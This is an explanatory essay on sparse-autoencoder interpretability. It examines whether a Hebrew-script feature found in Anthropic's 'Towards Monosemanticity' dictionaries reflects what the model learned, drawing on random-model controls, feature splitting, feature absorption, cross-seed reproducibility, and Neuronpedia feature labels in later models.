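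The second intervention, pinning, holds a feature at a high value while the model generates text. Unlike ablation, which tests whether the model needs a feature where it normally fires, pinning tests whether the feature can produce a behavior where it would not normally occur. Bricken and colleagues gave the model a prompt with an obvious continuation, the numbers from 1 to 10 separated by commas, and set the Arabic feature to the highest value they had observed. They report that text generated with pinned features matches the features' interpretations. The paper describes no pinning experiment for the Hebrew feature.

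### Does the feature reflect the model or only its data?

Hebrew letters stand out in the input, so an autoencoder might recover a Hebrew feature even from a network that has learned nothing about Hebrew. Bricken and colleagues tested how much structure comes from the data alone by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of transformer A and training a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling preserves the range of individual weights but destroys what the model has learned.

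Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them convincingly.

"Towards Monosemanticity" also scored the features automatically. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on new text. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's, because a feature that fires on one token is very easy to explain. Among features not tied to a single token, the real model's features scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

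In a second test, Claude used the explanation of a feature to judge which tokens the feature should make more likely. Half the candidate tokens came from the feature's top logit weights and half were chosen at random. Median accuracy was 74 percent for the real model's features, 53 percent for its neurons and 50 percent (chance) for the shuffled model.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the criticism to larger models. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of trained and randomized Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then used a language model to predict, from an explanation of each feature, whether marked tokens in a text activated it. In many settings, especially in larger models, features from trained and randomized networks scored about equally well.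 Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared.

In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in randomized models stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues say that high average scores do not establish that autoencoders find learned features, but that their result does not show that autoencoders fail to find them. They also write that Bricken and colleagues found automated scores effective at separating trained from random one-layer models. That is true of the output test, but on the activation test the shuffled model had the higher median.

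*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, partly answers this criticism. On Pythia-1B, features from the trained model did only slightly better than features from a random one on automated interpretability, but much better on most tests that use labeled concepts. In one exception, the random model did better on a test of how well removing features disrupts the classifier for one concept while leaving others intact. Evidence from interventions can therefore be open to the same criticism, although that test measures effects on added classifiers, not on the model's own next-token predictions.

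For A/1/416, the criticism mainly weakens the evidence from activations. A feature that fired only on the byte \xd7 would look highly specific to Hebrew, and a random network could easily produce one. A/1/416 responds to more than a single token, but a clean histogram cannot show that the model learned to use the feature. The criticism does not undermine the separate peak of Hebrew logit weights, because that peak depends on output weights that were not used to train the autoencoder. Random output weights would not be expected to raise Hebrew characters together, and Heap and colleagues did not test output effects.

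The logit weights are strong evidence that the model uses neuron activity typical of Hebrew text to predict Hebrew, but weaker evidence that the autoencoder has divided this activity correctly and that A/1/416 is the right unit for describing what the model does with Hebrew. In a trained model, almost any direction typical of this activity would probably raise the logits of Hebrew tokens, including the average activity on Hebrew text minus the average on all text.

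*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. The paper trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping either the feature directions or the patterns that activate them at or near random starting values. These restricted autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's behavior. A direction fixed at random would be unlikely to produce the Hebrew peak of A/1/416, but one that training had adjusted slightly might. None of the paper's four measures involves logit weights.

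## Does the same feature appear in larger dictionaries and other models?

If A/1/416 is the right unit for describing how the model handles Hebrew, a similar feature should appear when researchers change the dictionary size or retrain the model. The comparison is complicated because even run A/1 splits Hebrew across at least two features.

### Two features for one script

The UTF-8 encoding may explain why the dictionary has a separate feature, A/1/1016, for the lead byte \xd7. After a finished letter, the next token may be a whole letter, a space or another \xd7. After \xd7, only a second byte is valid, and for the 27 Hebrew letters it lies between \x90 and \xaa. A feature's logit weights are the same wherever it fires, so a single feature would not suit both positions.

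In the Tamil cycle that Bricken and colleagues describe, the tokenizer splits the letter ண into \xe0\xae and \xa3. The first token roughly identifies the Unicode block, and the second identifies the character. Their Chinese example is closer to Hebrew because the tokenizer keeps common Chinese characters whole and splits others. One feature fires on both whole characters and the last pieces of split ones, because the same tokens can follow either. Another feature fires only on the first pieces of split characters.

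By analogy with Chinese, the Hebrew cycle should skip A/1/1016 for letters that the tokenizer keeps whole. If the tokenizer splits the first letter of שלום ("shalom") but not the second, \xd7 should activate A/1/1016, \xa9 should complete ש and activate A/1/416, and the single token ל should activate A/1/416 again. This sequence is an inference and assumes that A/1/416 doesn't activate on \xd7. Even if it is right, the model didn't learn the two features as a coordinated pair. Bricken and colleagues point out that such features interact only through the text, where one kind of token regularly follows another.

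### What happens as the dictionary grows

One feature in a small dictionary can become several related features in a larger one, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64. Run A/0 (512 features) has one base64 feature, which seems to fire on every base64 token. A/1 (4,096 features) has three, and A/2 (16,384 features) has many more.

Of the three base64 features in A/1, one responds to letters and another to digits, apparently because of the tokenizer. It would have merged two neighboring digits into one token, so after a single digit the model can rule out another digit. The third feature responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The researchers worked this out after noticing its strong response to the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces. The letter and digit features resemble the Hebrew pair because the features in each pair differ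 according to how the tokenizer splits the text.

To trace splits between runs, the researchers compare activations. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ list the strengths of two features over the same tokens, and let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of tokens on which each one fires. Their masked cosine similarity is

$$s=\max\big(\cos(\mathbf{a}_A,\mathbf{b}_A),\ \cos(\mathbf{a}_B,\mathbf{b}_B)\big)$$

where the subscript restricts a list to those tokens. The cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if the features never fire together.

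The restriction matters when one feature is much narrower than the other. If a broad Hebrew feature fires with strength 1 on 1,000 tokens, and a narrow one fires with strength 1 on 100 of them, their ordinary cosine similarity is $100/\sqrt{1000\times100}$, or about 0.32. On just the 100 tokens where the narrow feature fires, the similarity is 1. The researchers connect two features if their masked similarity exceeds about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the diagram readable. The resulting graph is more complicated than a tree because features merge as well as split from one run to the next.

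By this measure, A/1/416 and A/1/1016 would not be linked to each other if they never fire on the same token, but both would be linked to an A/0 feature that covered all Hebrew text. "Towards Monosemanticity" names no Hebrew feature in A/0 or A/2 and gives no count of Hebrew splits. The base64 counts are a poor substitute because rarer features keep appearing as dictionaries grow, so A/0 may have no separate feature for a script as rare as Hebrew.

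### Is there a right level of detail?

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an idealized set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters, because features that lead to similar predictions should produce similar patterns of neuron activity. A smaller dictionary would summarize the model, covering roughly the same ground with fewer, less specific features. On this view, A/1/416 could stand for a cluster of finer Hebrew features, and the exact size of the dictionary would matter little. The researchers hold this view loosely and allow that there may be no correct number of features.

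In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. In a procedure they call stitching, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A drop in error meant that the feature carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise meant that the smaller dictionary already represented that information, so it was counted twice.

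"Towards Monosemanticity" reports both kinds. The new information is a problem for the idea that a small dictionary summarizes everything in a large one. For example, if A/0 has no Hebrew feature, studying A/0 would never reveal A/1/416.

Their other finding bears more directly on the conjecture about unlimited size. Some features in large dictionaries looked like combinations of several features from a smaller one. If each input has one of three colors and one of three shapes, six features can describe the inputs, with two active at a time. With nine features, one for each combination, only one is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favors a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features. Leask and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the feature directions of other autoencoders, which often broke features into meaningful parts. A feature for Einstein split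 into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

A very large dictionary might contain features for Hebrew in prayer books and Hebrew in software menus that are just combinations of Hebrew with a topic. Bricken and colleagues anticipated this worry, but they argue that the model itself uses some combinations as features. A model that represents "the" and physics separately can only add the two sets of predictions together, while a dedicated feature for "the" in physics can make sharper predictions. Even if a feature's direction decomposes neatly into simpler ones, the model may still use the combination, because a combined feature could point partway toward each of its parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

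### Why a Hebrew feature might have gaps

A larger dictionary can also make a broad feature miss some of its cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, which are easy to check. One feature in Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words that start with S, and did so fairly well, but it didn't fire on "short". A separate feature specific to "short" fired instead.

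This narrower feature had taken over the information about the first letter, which the researchers call feature absorption. Its direction had only a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth the size of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

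The sparsity penalty explains it. Suppose that every occurrence of a Hebrew word such as של ("of") activates two underlying directions, $\mathbf{p}$ for Hebrew script and $\mathbf{c}$ for that word. They are at right angles, each has length one, and each is present with strength 1. An autoencoder has two ways to rebuild $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ exactly:

- With separate features for script and word, the strengths are 1 and 1, and the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$.
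- With one feature in the direction $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$, the strength is $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$.

Activating one feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two, so training favors turning off the Hebrew feature on של. This doesn't worsen the reconstruction, because the word never appears outside Hebrew script. In a simulation with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found absorption when they let one feature fire only if another did, but not when the features fired independently.

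They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including some with the L1 penalty used for A/1, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Any particular Hebrew letter or word is in Hebrew script, so a feature for one could absorb part of A/1/416. In a random sample, the Arabic feature missed the prefix "al-" five times, and a narrower Arabic feature, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. This suggests absorption, but Bricken and colleagues did not test whether the narrower feature had absorbed part of the broader one. A/1/1016 fits the description of an absorbing feature less well, because it promotes second bytes, while an absorbing feature would also promote what A/1/416 promotes.

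In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how common such gaps are. They gave a language model examples that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. They sampled features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B and dropped those that were too rare or that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

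Human judges found 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent for other real examples, so the texts themselves did not cause the failures. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, as expected if absorption occurs.

Serious gaps therefore affect a minority of readable features, at least among those that survive the filtering. But this test counts texts, while the 0.55 correlation between A/1/416 and its proxy depends on individual tokens. A Hebrew feature that failed to fire on half the tokens in every passage could still get a perfect score on Tian and colleagues' test.

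### The same feature in a second transformer

Transformer B differs from A only in its random starting point. For each feature in A/1, Bricken and colleagues found the feature in B/1, the matching dictionary for B, whose activations correlated most strongly with it across about 41 million tokens. The best match for A/1/416 is B/1/1901, with a correlation of 0.92. The median across all features is 0.72, compared with 0.46 when the same search is run on neurons. The Hebrew feature is therefore unusually reproducible, as are the other three features the paper studies closely, whose correlations range from 0.85 to 0.92.

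The 0.92 correlation between the two Hebrew features also helps to interpret the much lower 0.55 correlation with the proxy. In a simple linear model, if the features departed from the proxy in unrelated ways, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with the proxy, which is at most 0.55. The features must therefore share most of their departures from the proxy. Some of this is probably shared variation in strength within Hebrew text, and some may be gaps and false alarms in the same places. Random accidents of training can't account for most of the mismatch. Shared punctuation and splits between bytes are more likely causes, because they are identical for both transformers.

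B/1/1901 also resembles A/1/416 in its effect on the output, with a separate peak of logit weights. For the Arabic pair, the logit weights correlate at only 0.23, although the activations correlate at 0.91. The researchers attribute this to interference on the many tokens that don't matter. To focus on those that do, they multiplied a feature's activation at each position by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. Features that matched by activation mostly matched on this measure too, so they were helping to predict the same tokens.

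Bricken and colleagues call agreement between two such similar models "the most minimal version of universality". Even this much agreement isn't guaranteed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features trained with different seeds shared only 30 percent of them. Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the design behind A/1, were more stable than a newer design that keeps a fixed number of features active. A/1/416 had a close match even though both the transformer and the autoencoder changed, which looks like a harder test, but that match is little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

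*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) partly explains why dictionaries trained with different seeds learn different features. Stable features, which recur across seeds, carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms. In a synthetic model, different seeds recovered the same small subspace but divided it into different features. If this holds for Hebrew, a general feature such as A/1/416 should recur more reliably than features for single letters or words. Two large dictionaries could then represent Hebrew in the same subspace but with different features.

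### Hebrew features in later models

Larger models have features that seem related to A/1/416. Neuronpedia gives each feature a label, usually written by a language model, and lists the tokens whose logits it raises most. The table shows nine features with "Hebrew" in a label.

| Model and layer | Features in dictionary | Label, shortened | Tokens raised most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 262,000 | Hebrew language | Hebrew letters, led by mem and shin |
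| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | 16,000 | Hebrew and Arabic characters | "shu", "respectivamente" |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1,048,576 | Hebrew characters | The letter yod, then "Y" and "Yun" |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 34 | 131,000 | Hebrew names and phrases | The letter alef, then a Polish word |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 34 | 131,000 | Hebrew and international languages | The letter qof, then a Chinese character |
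| Gemma 2 27B, layer 34 | 131,000 | Hebrew characters or Hebrew-derived tokens | Japanese and English words |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | 24,576 | Hebrew characters and words | Arabic letters and bytes |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 24,576 | Hebrew words or phrases | Arabic letters and bytes |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | 24,576 | Hebrew text | Arabic letters and bytes |

The layer 22 feature in Gemma 3 4B is most like A/1/416, since all ten of its top tokens are Hebrew. The Gemma 2 2B feature, which comes from the dictionary that Tian and colleagues sampled, is much narrower. It raises yod by 1.68, more than twice as much as any other token. Several of the next-highest tokens contain Y or J, the Latin letters that usually stand for yod, so the feature may partly represent a sound.

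The table shows a general Hebrew feature in one dictionary and single-letter features in larger ones. Feature splitting could explain this contrast, but so could the differences in model and layer between the dictionaries. The three features from Gemma 2 27B share a dictionary, which shows that several Hebrew-labeled features can coexist, but not that they replaced a broader one. Testing for splitting requires dictionaries of several sizes for the same layer. Bloom's *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small* provides such a set, though anyone searching it for Hebrew would have to be careful with the labels.

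GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the three GPT-2 features "Hebrew", but their top tokens point to Arabic. Neuronpedia displays raw bytes as stand-in characters, and the top token for all three features is Ù, which stands for \xd9, a lead byte of Arabic letters. Hebrew's \xd7 would appear as ×, which is in none of the three lists. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, described the layer 7 feature as responding to non-Latin scripts, "particularly Arabic letters". The three labelling errors are probably not independent. The features also share several of the tokens they lower most, including "Cly" and "upiter", and may be one direction that persists from layer to layer.

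A feature's label can be correct even when it doesn't match the feature's outputs, because the direct path to the output may reveal little about a feature in the middle of a deep model. That could explain the outputs "shu" and "respectivamente" at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. The GPT-2 features are different because their outputs are coherent and belong to another script.
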